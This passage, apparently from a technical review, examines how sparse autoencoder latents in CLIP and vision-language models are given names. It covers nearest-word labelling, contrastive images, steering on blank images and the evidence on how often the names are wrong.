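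These measurements come from SAEs trained on images and texts together. An SAE trained on images alone, like DN-CBM's, does not need to distinguish images from texts and can store what all images share in its bias, so its directions may contain less of the gap. Zaigrajew and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. One of their image-trained SAEs leaves 0.7% of the variance unexplained for ImageNet pictures and 6% for captions, so its directions can reproduce most of a text embedding. But it uses more than 1,000 active latents in a space of 768 dimensions, so this is weak evidence that any single direction matches a single word.

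Papadimitriou and colleagues also looked for pairs of latents that link an image to its caption. For latents $i$ and $j$ with directions of length 1, their bridge score is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb E\big[z_i^{\text{img}}\,z_j^{\text{txt}}\big]\,(p_i\cdot p_j)$$

averaged over matching pairs. It is high when $i$ is active on the image, $j$ is active on the caption and their directions are similar. The links are often many-to-many. A visual latent for surfboards, for example, connects to a whole cluster of text latents for related descriptions. The nearest word picks one member of such a cluster, and a slightly different vocabulary might pick another.

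### Words with several senses, and pictures of words

CLIP gives "crane" one embedding, although the word means both a bird and a machine. *From What to How* documents what follows from this in classification. Dreyer and colleagues estimated how much each latent contributes to the similarity between an image and a class name, by multiplying the latent's activation by the gradient of the similarity:

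$$R_c=z_c\,\frac{\partial\,\cos(x,t)}{\partial z_c}$$

They worked out the usual range of this contribution on training images of the class. Then they looked for images outside the class that matched its name with high confidence, and flagged latents whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above average. They inspected the flagged latents by hand and found over 220 failures. The causes were words with several senses, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", text in the image, and accidental correlations in the data.

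Classifiers trained directly on image embeddings handled the ambiguous words and the writing much better than comparison with text did. The two kinds of crane can therefore be told apart by their image embeddings, and the confusion comes from the word. An SAE may well have a separate latent for each kind, but a nearest-word rule could name both "crane".

Choosing the nearest word could also miss the right word altogether. Suppose one latent responds to the bird called a crane and another to the machine, their directions are perpendicular, and the embedding of "crane" lies halfway between them. Its cosine with each is then 0.71. If "heron" has a cosine of 0.8 with the bird latent, that latent is named "heron", although it responds to cranes and "crane" was in the list. A phrase such as "construction crane" would help name the machine latent. Dreyer and colleagues found that sentence templates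 such as "an image of" reduced errors caused by text in the image, but did less for words with several senses.

Text in images causes a different problem, because CLIP recognizes written words as well as objects. The pictures that most activate the "dog" unit in *Sparse CLIP* include photographs, abstract logos and images of text. "Dog" is a reasonable name for the unit, but someone who uses it to detect animals will get false alarms from signs with the word "dog" on them.

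Dreyer and colleagues used about 21,000 ImageNet class names as labels, and many latents matched none of them strongly. Some of these latents responded to clip art, game renderings, US states or pairs of similar-looking objects. A rule that always assigns the closest class name would name them after some object, even where an ordinary word like "clipart" would fit but isn't on the list.

### Whether there is a fixed latent to name

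Training the same SAE twice, with different random starting values, can produce different latents. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this on SigLIP2 with five SAEs of 4,096 latents each. They paired the directions of two SAEs one to one, in the way that makes the average cosine as high as possible:

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\frac1h\sum_{c=1}^{h}p_c\cdot p'_{\pi(c)}$$

where $h$ is the number of latents and $\pi$ is the pairing. The result was 0.16. For the 512 latents with the highest average activation in each SAE it was 0.92, and these accounted for about 99% of all activation. If the pairs are roughly the same in both calculations, the other 3,584 latents average about 0.05, no better than unrelated directions would.

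Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that SAEs are reliable for frequently used latents and that the others call for caution. The stable latents include "red" and "two women", and the unstable ones include "yaks" and "valentines day hearts". However, a latent for yaks has a low average activation mainly because yaks are rare, and it may be the most informative latent for a photograph of a yak. The names that would make an explanation specific are therefore among the most likely to disappear when someone retrains the SAE.

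A name can be accurate even if the latent is unstable. If one SAE has a latent that activates on yaks and only on yaks, "yak" describes it, whether or not another SAE has such a latent. But instability makes it doubtful that CLIP itself represents yaks along that direction.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, give a reason to think that much of the instability comes from the SAE and not from the model it is trained on. They generated artificial data from known directions and tested whether SAEs could recover them. The average cosine between a TopK SAE's directions and the true ones was 0.98 with 3,072 directions, but 0.18 with 12,288. Since the SAE failed even on data made of sparse sums of fixed directions, disagreement between two SAEs trained on CLIP does not show that CLIP has no such directions.

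Their replacement, ConSDL, has no encoder. An encoder estimates all activations in one step, and Choi and colleagues argue that its errors shift the dictionary in different ways in different runs. For every input, ConSDL solves the same nonnegative lasso problem as SpLiCE, but with a dictionary that it learns. The lasso penalty makes the nonzero activations too small, so ConSDL recomputes them without the penalty and then updates the dictionary. An extra loss term keeps latents that are active together from becoming duplicates.

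On artificial data, ConSDL recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On CLIP, about 9,000 of its 12,288 latents reappeared in other runs with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with 4,000 for a standard SAE. Across four models, its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent than the average of six other SAEs, but only 1.9% more consistent than the best of them. The gain for its activations was larger, at 13.3% over the best competitor. ConSDL takes more computation to train, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

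Greater stability may make naming harder. A standard SAE had one latent for beer bottles and other beer-related objects, while ConSDL had five latents close to it for more specific features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A single "Golden Retriever" latent in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, covering features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Few of these have a common one-word name, so with a list of frequent words, several might well be labelled "beer" or "retriever". Choi and colleagues also trained on a layer before CLIP's shared output space, so their latents would need a further projection before a nearest-word rule could be applied.

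### Rebuilding labelled concepts from latents

If latents correspond to human concepts, a few of them should be enough to rebuild the direction of any given concept. Rocchi and colleagues tested this with directions from a concept bottleneck model trained on human-labelled concepts. These are not CLIP's word embeddings, so the test bears on nearest-word naming only indirectly. For each labelled direction $v_i$, they looked for a sparse nonnegative combination $\alpha_i$ of the SAE's directions $D$ that comes close to it. Coverage is the share of squared length that the combinations reproduce:

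$$\mathrm{Cov}=\frac{\sum_i\|\alpha_i^{\top}D\|^2}{\sum_i\|v_i\|^2}$$

They also measured how well a linear map could predict the labelled concepts' activations from those of all the latents ($R^2$). To compute a third measure, alignment, they found each latent's highest correlation with any labelled concept, once for directions and once for activations, and averaged the results. As a control, they ran the same tests on an SAE with random weights. The results below are for TopK SAEs on a vision transformer.

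| Dataset | SAE | Coverage | $R^2$ | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | trained | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| | random | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| CUB (birds) | trained | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| | random | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

The random SAE has far better coverage than the trained one, so coverage alone cannot measure meaning. Random directions are spread throughout the space, and when there are twice as many of them as dimensions, as in these SAEs, there is an even chance that their nonnegative combinations can reach every point. Trained directions concentrate where the data are, and their nonnegative combinations cannot reach the rest of the space.

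On ImageNet, the trained SAE does clearly better on the other two columns. Its latents jointly contain most of the information about the labelled concepts, since a linear map recovers 76% of the variance. Individual latents match the concepts much less well, though some of this mismatch is unavoidable because the average includes latents for things nobody labelled. On birds, training did not improve the alignment. An SAE can therefore contain the information about a concept without having any one latent that can accurately be named after it.

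The results of Rocchi and colleagues also suggest a trade-off. Sparser codes gave latents whose directions were closer to labelled concepts, but the SAE as a whole recovered fewer of them.

### Training the fit in

One response to these problems is to stop hoping that directions will match words and to train the model so that they do. *Sparse CLIP* changes CLIP's own training in two ways. It widens the final output from 768 to 55,296 coordinates, and it replaces negative values with zero. The similarity of an image $x$ and a text $y$ is then a sum of terms that cannot be negative:

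$$x\cdot y=\sum_c x_c\,y_c$$

A coordinate can make an image more similar to its caption only if it is active on both. Most coordinates became active on both images and texts, unlike those in the SAEs of Papadimitriou and colleagues. In the sparser of the two models trained this way, about 260 coordinates are active on a typical input.

*Sparse CLIP* names a coordinate by feeding 98,619 words through the text encoder and finding those that activate the coordinate most. For embeddings of length 1, the activation of coordinate $c$ on a word is the cosine between the word's embedding and the $c$-th axis. The method is therefore nearest-word naming with an axis in place of a decoder direction. However, the axis is learned from images and captions together, so the modality gap should interfere much less.

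The images for one unit show British currency, buildings and food, but the words that activate it are mostly names of cities. Naming the unit after its top word would still repeat the "prague" error, and the paper notes that many geographical units show this pattern. It reports that top words and top images match closely for most units, but does not give a count of correct names.

The less sparse model averages 75.6% on six classification benchmarks, against 75.1% for a dense model trained on the same data, though it is slightly worse on ImageNet. Both sparse models are worse at retrieval. The sparser one ranks the right COCO image first for 41.8% of captions, compared with 45.5% for the dense model, possibly because the sparse models mostly represent the main subject, while COCO captions often mention several things. The larger drawback is that the method requires training CLIP from scratch,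 in this case on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. The names describe the new model and do not apply to the CLIP models already in use.

Kulkarni and colleagues repaired the SAE and left CLIP unchanged. Their SAE reads a layer inside CLIP, and they gave each of its 65,536 latents two scores. The interpretability score measures how well the latent's activations match its CLIP-Dissect label. The steerability score measures how similar that label is to a one-word answer from the vision-language model LLaVA. To get the answer, they gave LLaVA a blank white image, set the latent to a high value and asked what the image showed. A latent labelled "bread" made LLaVA output "bread", but one labelled "race" made it output "truth".

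Of all latents, 38.7% were above average for interpretability and 43.9% for steerability. If the two scores were independent, about 17% of latents would be above average on both. The actual share was 18.8%, so the scores are nearly unrelated, and a label that fits what activates a latent is only a weak guide to what the latent does to LLaVA's output. Another 36.3% of latents were below average on both scores. Because the cut-offs are averages, these shares do not measure how many latents are good in absolute terms.

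The CB-SAE method keeps the 30,000 latents with the highest combined scores and deletes the rest. It then adds new latents for concepts that the user wants but the remaining latents don't cover. A smaller CLIP model scores how well each concept fits each training image, and the new latents learn to reproduce those scores. Further loss terms restore the reconstruction and make the new latents better at steering.

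| Latents | Interpretability | Steerability (white image) |
|---|---|---|
| all latents of the original SAE | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| the 30,000 kept | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| the new latents | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| CB-SAE as a whole | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from deleting low-scoring latents, which raises any average. The new latents have the best interpretability scores, but CLIP models provided both their training signal and those scores, although the two models differ in size. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how reliable CLIP-Dissect's labels are. CB-SAE deletes 35,536 latents, more than half of the original dictionary. Only 23,763 latents were below average on both scores, so at least 11,773 of the deleted ones were above average on one or the other. Some of these may have steered well but lacked a clear label because they represent things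 the vocabulary could not express.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid naming visual latents altogether. Language models such as Gemma already have SAEs with labelled latents, and in models like LLaVA a small projector turns the output of a vision encoder into tokens that the language model can process. Their method, VISTA, trains the projector so that the language model's SAE can reconstruct these image tokens:

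$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\big\|\mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\big\|^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for producing the right text. In the second, $e^l$ is the representation of the image tokens at layer $l$ of the language model, and $M$ is the set of layers where the constraint applies. The vision encoder, the language model and its SAEs stay fixed. To interpret part of an image, one looks up the existing labels of the latents that that part's token activates.

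With this constraint, the most active latents' labels matched something in the image more than three times as often as without it, as judged by a language model. Kravets and colleagues also changed the vision-language model's output by adding or subtracting the SAE's directions at chosen tokens. This worked better for removing and replacing objects than methods that steer with visual latents, which is evidence that the labels are connected to how the language model uses the image. Scores on ordinary benchmarks mostly improved with LLaMA-3.1-8B but generally fell slightly with the smallest Gemma model.

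The labels describe the image as the language model receives it, after a projector has learned to favour whatever a text SAE can express. A visual pattern that has no counterpart among the text latents can't get its own label, and any error in the existing labels carries over. The method also locates objects less accurately with CLIP than with other encoders. Kravets and colleagues found that, with the smallest Gemma model, the token that most activated an object's latent lay inside the object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 20% for CLIP. In a picture that contains a cat, a CLIP token from a patch that shows only background can therefore activate the "cat" latent.

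## Telling what a latent responds to from what appears beside it

Several of the methods that Bouanani and colleagues tested named a latent for spider webs "spider", because most photographs of webs have a spider in them. Using more top images would not have prevented this mistake. More images help rule out accidental similarities, but if 90% of web photographs include a spider, about 27 of 30 top images will show one, and so will about 90 of 100.

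Images of webs without spiders, or of spiders without webs, could show whether a latent responds to the web or the spider. Webs without spiders are rare. If the latent responds to the web, spiders without webs leave it inactive, so they never appear among its top images. To find such images, a method has to look further down the ranking.

### Striking out the words that inactive images share

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, introduced contrastive images, which resemble a unit's top images but activate it weakly. Their method for naming neurons, FALCON, crops each top image to the region that drives the activation and uses CLIP to find the five closest captions in LAION-400M. To score a word from those captions, FALCON takes the highest similarity between each image and any of its captions that contain the word. It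 then averages these values over the images.

One neuron responded to komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. Its highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30), followed by "shaggy" (0.29), "coat", "komondor" and "corded". To find out which of these words matter, FALCON collects the contrastive images

$$L_i=\{x:\ h_i(x)<\epsilon,\quad h_{-i}(x)\cdot\bar h_{-i}\ge 0.7\}$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on image $x$, $\epsilon$ is the neuron's average activation, and $h_{-i}(x)$ is the rest of the network's representation of the image. The vector $\bar h_{-i}$ is the average of that remainder over the top images. The rule therefore selects images that the network represents much like the top images except at neuron $i$. FALCON captions them too and deletes every word that both sets share. For the komondor neuron it deleted "dog" and "white".

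Bouanani and colleagues call this deletion brittle because a word can be partly relevant. For example, every image that activates the neuron shows a dog, but deleting the rare word "komondor" leaves a list that could describe a rug.

FALCON also covers only part of a network. Kalibhat and colleagues explained a neuron only if more than ten images activated it above a high threshold, and only about 20% of neurons met this condition. This figure is the share of neurons with enough images to caption, though it is sometimes taken as the share with a clear meaning. Some neurons that met the condition had top images with nothing visible in common. When Kopf and colleagues tested FALCON on a ResNet-18, they could apply it only to layers 2 to 4.

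To cover more of the network, Kalibhat and colleagues examined groups of neurons. One neuron responded to both fly agaric mushrooms and coral, and another to both rockets and morels. The images that strongly activated both neurons showed only the texture of morels. An SAE should make searching for such groups less necessary, since it is meant to give each of these things its own latent.

In a user study of 115 neurons, people chose FALCON's words as the best explanation 86% of the time, MILAN's 13% of the time, and Network Dissection's almost never. However, participants saw both the activating and the contrastive images and had to pick the words that fitted only the activating ones. FALCON selects its words by this criterion, while the other two methods do not use the contrastive images.

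### Showing the contrast to a multimodal model

Bouanani and colleagues apply the idea to single units, including SAE latents, and replace the deletion of words with two gentler steps. For each top image $x_k^+$ they look for a partner:

$$x_k^-=\arg\max_{x:\ a(x)<\mu}\ \phi(x_k^+)\cdot\phi(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the latent's activation, $\mu$ its average over the probe set, and $\phi$ CLIP's image encoder, with embeddings scaled to length 1. The partner is the image most similar to $x_k^+$ among those that activate the latent less than average. For the spider-web latent, the partners showed spiders and insects but no webs.

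The contrastive images are first used to propose names. A multimodal model receives a grid of nine top images and a grid of their nine partners. It is prompted to name three concepts, of at most four words each, that are present in every image of the first grid and absent from the second.

Bouanani and colleagues tried this on 200 latents of an SAE trained on MSCOCO photographs. Of the 600 proposed names, 529 were distinct, compared with 390 when the model received only the top images. The new names also correlated better with the latents' activations for all but one of the InternVL models they tried. The largest gain, over 18%, came with the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3. One latent's top images showed women in various settings, and the model first proposed names about human activity. Its partners showed mostly men, and when the model also received these, it proposed names about women.

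### Subtracting the companion

Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), the second step, chooses among the candidate names. SemanticLens averages the CLIP embeddings of a unit's top images and picks the nearest word. CSP first removes from each embedding what it shares with its partner:

$$v_k=\phi(x_k^+)-\gamma\,\big(\phi(x_k^+)\cdot\phi(x_k^-)\big)\,\phi(x_k^-)$$

It then adds up the results, weighted by the latent's activation on each image, and chooses the word whose embedding has the highest dot product with the sum. The number $\gamma$ sets how much to remove. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the result is perpendicular to the partner's embedding.

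Suppose a latent responds to cartons, and its top images show cats sitting in them. Let "carton" be the direction $(1,0)$ and "cat" the direction $(0,1)$. An image that is 0.6 carton and 0.8 cat has the embedding $(0.6,0.8)$, so the nearest word is "cat". Its partner shows a cat without a carton and lies at $(0,1)$. The dot product of the two embeddings is 0.8, which gives

$$\gamma=1:\quad (0.6,0.8)-0.8\,(0,1)=(0.6,\,0)$$

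$$\gamma=0.5:\quad (0.6,0.8)-0.4\,(0,1)=(0.6,\,0.4)$$

Either way the latent becomes "carton". Any $\gamma$ above 0.25 would be enough here, since the cat's share then falls below 0.6.

A real partner may also contain something similar to the carton. If it shows a cat beside a cardboard box, its embedding might be $(0.28,0.96)$. Full subtraction then leaves $(0.34,-0.10)$, so "carton" still scores highest but loses almost half its weight. With $\gamma=0.5$ the result is $(0.47,0.35)$, which keeps more of both the carton and the cat. The choice of $\gamma$ is therefore a compromise between keeping the carton and removing the cat, and Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way of setting it.

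### How much the names improve

Bouanani and colleagues tested CSP on SAEs for a late layer of a CLIP vision transformer. They first used the class names of ImageNet-21k as candidates, then added names that a multimodal model proposed from either the top images alone or both grids. For the latents of a TopK SAE, the table gives the average activation on images generated from the chosen name, as a percentage of the latent's maximum on real images. "Linear explanations" is the earlier method of Oikarinen and Weng, which fits SigLIP's estimates to a unit's whole range of activations.

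| Method | Class names only | With names from top images | With names from both grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 50.4 | 53.1 | 53.6 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 53.2 | 55.8 | 57.8 |
| Linear explanations | 53.7 | 56.3 | 56.8 |
| CSP, $\gamma=1$ | 57.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| CSP, $\gamma=0.5$ | 57.3 | 59.7 | 62.2 |

CSP scores highest with every list of candidates. Going from CLIP-Dissect with class names to CSP with contrastive candidates adds 8.8 points, 4.0 from the method and 4.8 from the longer list. Names proposed from the top images alone provide more than half of the list's gain.

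CSP differs from SemanticLens in both its weighting by activation and its subtraction, but the subtraction seems to account for most of the improvement. With the weighting unchanged, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.9 lifted the score from 52.6 to 58.4. Simpler uses of the same partners did worse. Subtracting the partners' average embedding from that of the top images scored 52.4, and subtracting the similarity scores instead scored 53.4. A plain difference removes as much of the cat as the partner contains, whereas CSP removes an amount that depends on how much the two images share.

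The correct name for the spider-web latent came from the original list of class names. For another latent, the better name came from the candidates proposed from both grids. CSP had named it "animals in snow", which reached 73% of the maximum activation, and switched to "snow-covered ground", which reached 93%.

It is less clear how far these gains extend. The tests cover only the 200 latents with the highest average activation, out of the SAE's 49,152 (0.4%). On an SAE trained with an ordinary sparsity penalty, CSP scored 34.7 against 33.4 for CLIP-Dissect, and contrastive candidates added less than a point.

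The test on generated images also favours CSP. Contrastive images make names more specific, and this test cannot detect when a name is too specific. The correlation with SigLIP's estimates on real images is a better check because it also covers images that the name doesn't describe. On that measure CSP scored 30.2% with class names, barely above CLIP-Dissect's 29.7%, while linear explanations reached 34.4%. Linear explanations have an advantage here because they are fitted to the same kind of estimate that the test uses. Still, CSP clearly leads only at finding names whose generated images activate the latent strongly.

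### When the images are too much alike

One latent in the TopK SAE responds to elephants. The older methods named it correctly, but CSP named it "elephant tree", which is a plant. The contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat, so the subtraction removed most of what marks an elephant as an animal, and the result was closest to the plant's name. With $\gamma=0.5$, CSP chose "African elephant".

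A related problem arises when a latent responds only to two things together, such as a cat in a carton. Its most similar inactive images may all be cats without cartons. Subtracting them leaves "carton", although an empty carton would not activate the latent. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Revealing the combination would take both cats without cartons and cartons without cats, but the nearest neighbours may include only one of these.

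With medical images, the activating and contrastive sets usually match closely. Bouanani and colleagues trained an SAE on ISIC 2019, a set of skin-lesion photographs, and named 64 of its latents. The average CLIP similarity between the activating and contrastive sets was 0.96. For a single pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-0.96^2}=0.28$. This vector reflects whatever differs between the two photographs, including differences in framing or skin that are unrelated to the latent.

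With only the eight diagnostic classes as candidates, full subtraction gave the worst names of all the methods, with a correlation of 12.2% against 21.5% for CLIP-Dissect. Using candidates that GPT-5.2 proposed from both sets of images raised full subtraction's correlation to 21.6%, and setting $\gamma=0.5$ raised it to 25.3%. CLIP-Dissect reached 22.9% with the same candidates, so subtraction with $\gamma=0.5$ led by 2.4 points, or about one standard error.

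The individual cases are more persuasive than the averages. Several methods named one latent "trichoscopic close-up", after the technique used to take the photographs. The contrastive images were taken with the same technique, so the technique doesn't explain what the latent responds to. Only CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks", a name that a doctor looking for signs of melanoma could use. However, Bouanani and colleagues had no dermatologists check the names, and they say that fields like dermatology need expert evaluation.

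### Evidence against nearest neighbours

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, compared several sources of contrastive images and found that using nearest neighbours made names worse. They named latents of SAEs trained on synthetic faces, microscope images of tumour tissue and satellite images. To test a name, they showed GPT-4.1 up to 100 held-out images that activate the latent and up to 100 that do not, and asked which contained the named concept. The table gives the average F1 score in per cent.

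| Contrastive images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| random inactive images | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| nearest neighbours | 58.6–59.7 | 63.4–64.1 | 61.7–61.8 |
| generated images | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random contrast images helped with faces and satellite views, but neighbours did worse than no contrast on every dataset. These differences are well above the noise Meissen and colleagues measured, which was under one point for each dataset. They conclude that real images which differ only in the target concept are rare.

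Meissen and colleagues make the generated images by moving an image's embedding along the latent's direction, once to a high activation and once to a low one, and turning each result into a picture with an image generator. Ideally, the two pictures show, for example, the same face with and without glasses. This works for things that can be added or removed, and generated images gave the best names for faces. It is much less clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water.

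These results conflict less directly with those of Bouanani and colleagues than it may seem. Meissen and colleagues move an embedding along the latent's direction and then retrieve the real image closest to it. Their rule, as written, doesn't require the latent to be inactive on that image, so some of the supposed negatives may show the concept. Bouanani and colleagues accept only images with below-average activation. The datasets also differ. Images within a collection of faces, tissue or satellite tiles resemble one another far more than ImageNet photographs do, and CSP's own trouble with skin lesions suggests that close matches work badly in such collections.

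But Bouanani and colleagues never compare their partner images with random inactive ones, so their results show that contrast helps but not whether careful matching does. Matching clearly helps with the web, because a random photograph is unlikely to contain a spider and so would not show whether the latent responds to the web or the spider. For many other latents, a random contrast may do just as well with less work.

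Meissen and colleagues also question using only the images that activate a latent most strongly. For tissue images, the best names came from images drawn at random from above the 40th percentile of a latent's positive activations, which scored 69.9%, compared with 63.6% for the most extreme images. The gap was similar for satellite images, and high activations worked better only for faces. One latent responded to hypochromasia, an unusually pale staining of tissue, but was most active on empty slides, which are pale because they contain no tissue. Drawing from a wider range avoids such outliers. It also brings in more varied images, which are more likely to include some where the feature appears without its usual companion.

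No choice of images makes the test fully reliable. Meissen and colleagues warn that a wrong name can score well if it is correlated with the right one. Suppose a latent responds to spider webs. If nearly all the held-out images with webs also contain spiders, and few other images do, "spider" will predict the latent's activity almost as well as "spider web". In that case, the test set needs contrastive images as much as the naming step does.

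### Asking a model what it sees in a blank image

Ferrando and colleagues avoid the companion by removing the picture. They work with vision-language models, in which a vision encoder passes its output to a language model that can describe it. They feed the encoder a plain white image and add the latent's decoder direction $p_c$ to the encoder's representation at every position $j$:

$$h_j(\text{white})\ \leftarrow\ h_j(\text{white})+\alpha\,p_c$$

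Then they ask the language model to describe the highlighted element in the image. They choose the steering strength $\alpha$ on a validation set of 500 latents. Black images and random noise gave similar results to white images.

Steering takes little compute because it needs no probe set and only one image per description. It uses no photographs, so it cannot confuse a web with the spider beside it. Ferrando and colleagues also propose a hybrid, which gives the model the top-activating images and adds the decoder direction while the model processes them. The table compares the three methods by AUC on generated images, using masks that hide the inactive parts of the top images.

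| Method | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top images | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Hybrid | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.823 |

Steering alone is the weakest of the three, though it nearly matches top images in the later layer of Gemma 3. The hybrid is best throughout, and with heatmaps instead of masks it reaches 0.838 in the middle layer and 0.908 in the later one. Steering improves as the language model grows from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters.

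A language model will produce a description whatever input it receives, so these scores need a control. Without steering, the largest Gemma 3 model described the white image as a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller ones correctly reported a blank image. Ferrando and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure for 1,000 latents, replacing each latent's direction with a random one of the same length, and again with the direction of another latent. The AUC fell from 0.691 to 0.439 and 0.448 respectively, slightly below chance. The activation on generated images fell from 0.353 to 0.008. Descriptions from steering are therefore specific to the latent and not a product of the prompt.

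The same control shows that a CLIP score, another common measure, is weak evidence on its own that a description belongs to the latent. Descriptions from random directions had an average score of 0.179, compared with 0.186 for those from real steering and 0.190 for those from top images.

Ferrando and colleagues did not test the hybrid with random directions added while the model processed the top images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the hybrid's gain depends on adding the right direction. A random direction would probably help less, since random directions do so badly on a white image.

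### Backgrounds named as animals

In one of Ferrando and colleagues' examples, the model used a latent's top images to describe it as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering produced a description of a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries, and the hybrid method produced "Flowering tree branch". Ferrando and colleagues call the error in the first description contextual bias, because the latent responds to the background but the explainer names the animal in front of it.

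To measure the bias, they took the 300 latents whose IoU scores differed most between steering and top images. Gemma 3 sorted each description into background, animal or other. They counted the latents whose description from steering was classed as background and whose description from another method was classed as animal.

| Encoder | Images shown with | Top images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | masks | 23 | 12 |
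| | heatmaps | 125 | 116 |
| InternVL3 | masks | 19 | 13 |
| | heatmaps | 125 | 117 |

Steering has a count of zero in every row by definition, so the zeros are no evidence of its accuracy. If steering wrongly described an animal latent as background, the error would be counted against the other method. The latents were selected because two methods disagreed on them most, so the counts don't show how common the error is among the rest. The figures for Gemma 3 with heatmaps contain a misprint. The published percentage is 47.7%, but a count of 125 out of 300 is 41.7%, the percentage given for InternVL3, and 47.7% would require 143 latents.

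Even so, the error is several times rarer with masks, which hide the animal if the latent is inactive on it, than with heatmaps. The hybrid makes much less difference. With heatmaps it removes only eight or nine of the 125 cases, or 27 if the percentage for Gemma 3 is the correct figure.

Yet for Gemma 3, heatmaps have the higher AUC. This may be partly because objects that appear together also confound the generated-image test. An image generator asked for a bird perched on a branch will draw the branch too, which activates a branch latent and lets the wrong name pass. "Spider" failed the test only because the generated images evidently didn't include enough web to activate the latent. A stricter test would ask for the bird in an open sky and for the branch with no bird on it.

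### What activates a latent and what it makes a model say

Steering shows what a latent's direction makes a language model output, which can differ from what activates the latent. An image activates the latent through the SAE's encoder, while steering passes the decoder direction through the remaining layers and the language model. For example, in tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, steering with the "race" latent made LLaVA output "truth".

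Steering on a blank image may not fully separate what a latent responds to from what appears beside it either. Training adjusts a latent's decoder direction to help reconstruct the images on which the latent is active. If those images nearly always contain a spider, and no other latent fully accounts for it, the direction can partly encode the spider even though the web alone activates the latent. Steering can then produce a description that mentions a spider, even though the blank image contains none. A white image with the same vector added at every position is also unlike anything the encoder was trained on, so the description may partly reflect how the model handles unusual input.

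Steering can still help with naming despite these objections, because the tests measure activation. An AUC of 0.675 means that a picture generated from the steering description activates the latent more than a random photograph does about two times in three. What a latent makes the model say therefore predicts what activates it well above chance, though less accurately than descriptions from top images do. Steering can also describe properties that are hard to see in the top images. It described one latent as a blurred background that creates a sense of depth, and another as converging lines that recede into the distance. Someone looking at the photographs would probably have named their subjects instead.

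Steering and top images go wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them is evidence that a description is right. Ferrando and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each latent's two descriptions were. For both encoders, the more similar the two were, the better the description from top images scored on generated images. But if a latent's direction has come to include something that often appears beside its concept, both methods could give the same wrong name.

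To map the middle layer of Gemma 3, Ferrando and colleagues kept the best-scoring of the three descriptions for each latent, then dropped every latent whose description had an IoU below 0.2 or an activation below 0.3 on generated images. This left about 5,000 of the 7,690 latents that were ever active. This is not a count of correct names, because a correct description can have a low IoU and a description of the bird on its branch could pass both thresholds.

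## How often the assigned names are wrong

These names have no single error rate, partly because the rate depends on whether one counts every latent equally or weights each by its activation. In the SigLIP2 dictionaries that Papadimitriou and colleagues trained, 512 of the 4,096 latents accounted for about 99% of all activation. If those 512 had the right names and all the others had wrong ones, 87.5% of the names would be wrong, but the misnamed latents would account for only about 1% of the activation.

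The error rate depends partly on what counts as wrong. Someone who looks only at the top images will accept "bridges" for a latent that responds only to suspension bridges, while a stricter test would reject it. Studies differ in what they count as wrong and in their SAEs, vocabularies and naming methods, so averaging their figures would mean little.

### The DN-CBM user study

Rao and colleagues asked people to judge DN-CBM's names. They sorted the 8,192 latents of their SAE by alignment score and drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. For comparison they drew nine neurons, which here are single coordinates of CLIP's own 1,024-dimensional image embedding. CLIP-Dissect named the neurons from the same 20,000 words, and its similarity score sorted them into three bins of their own. (The published bin sizes of 250, 724 and 250 add up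 to 1,224, so 724 is probably a misprint for 524.)

For each latent or neuron, participants saw the assigned word and a grid of 12 images, the four that activated it most in each of ImageNet, Places365 and CC3M. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the word described it accurately. Anyone who found no common concept could answer "not applicable" to the second question. Examples at the start explained the scales. One paired yellow images with "yellow", which should score high on both questions, and another paired a jumble of images with "specified". Rao and colleagues circulated the survey internally and received 22 responses.

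The latents did better than the neurons on both consistency and naming. Consistency fell as the alignment score fell in both groups, and some of the least aligned latents seemed to have no recognisable concept. Other latents were consistent but had poor names, which Rao and colleagues think may reflect the limited vocabulary. They present the results as plots and do not count the names that participants rejected. Such a count would also require deciding which ratings on the five-point scale mean that a name is wrong.

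The latents got their names from the nearest-word rule and the neurons got theirs from CLIP-Dissect, so the latents' advantage in naming could come from a better rule or from SAE latents being easier to name. Showing the word beside the images may also have raised the ratings, because someone who reads "window" will look for windows. The "not applicable" option probably raised them too, by excluding incoherent latents from the name ratings, although DN-CBM also names those latents and a user may see them in an explanation.

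### What fifteen latents can show

The survey could yield up to 330 ratings, but 22 ratings of the same latent provide evidence only about that latent's name. More raters would make the judgment of each name more reliable, but the survey would need to cover more latents to show how common wrong names are.

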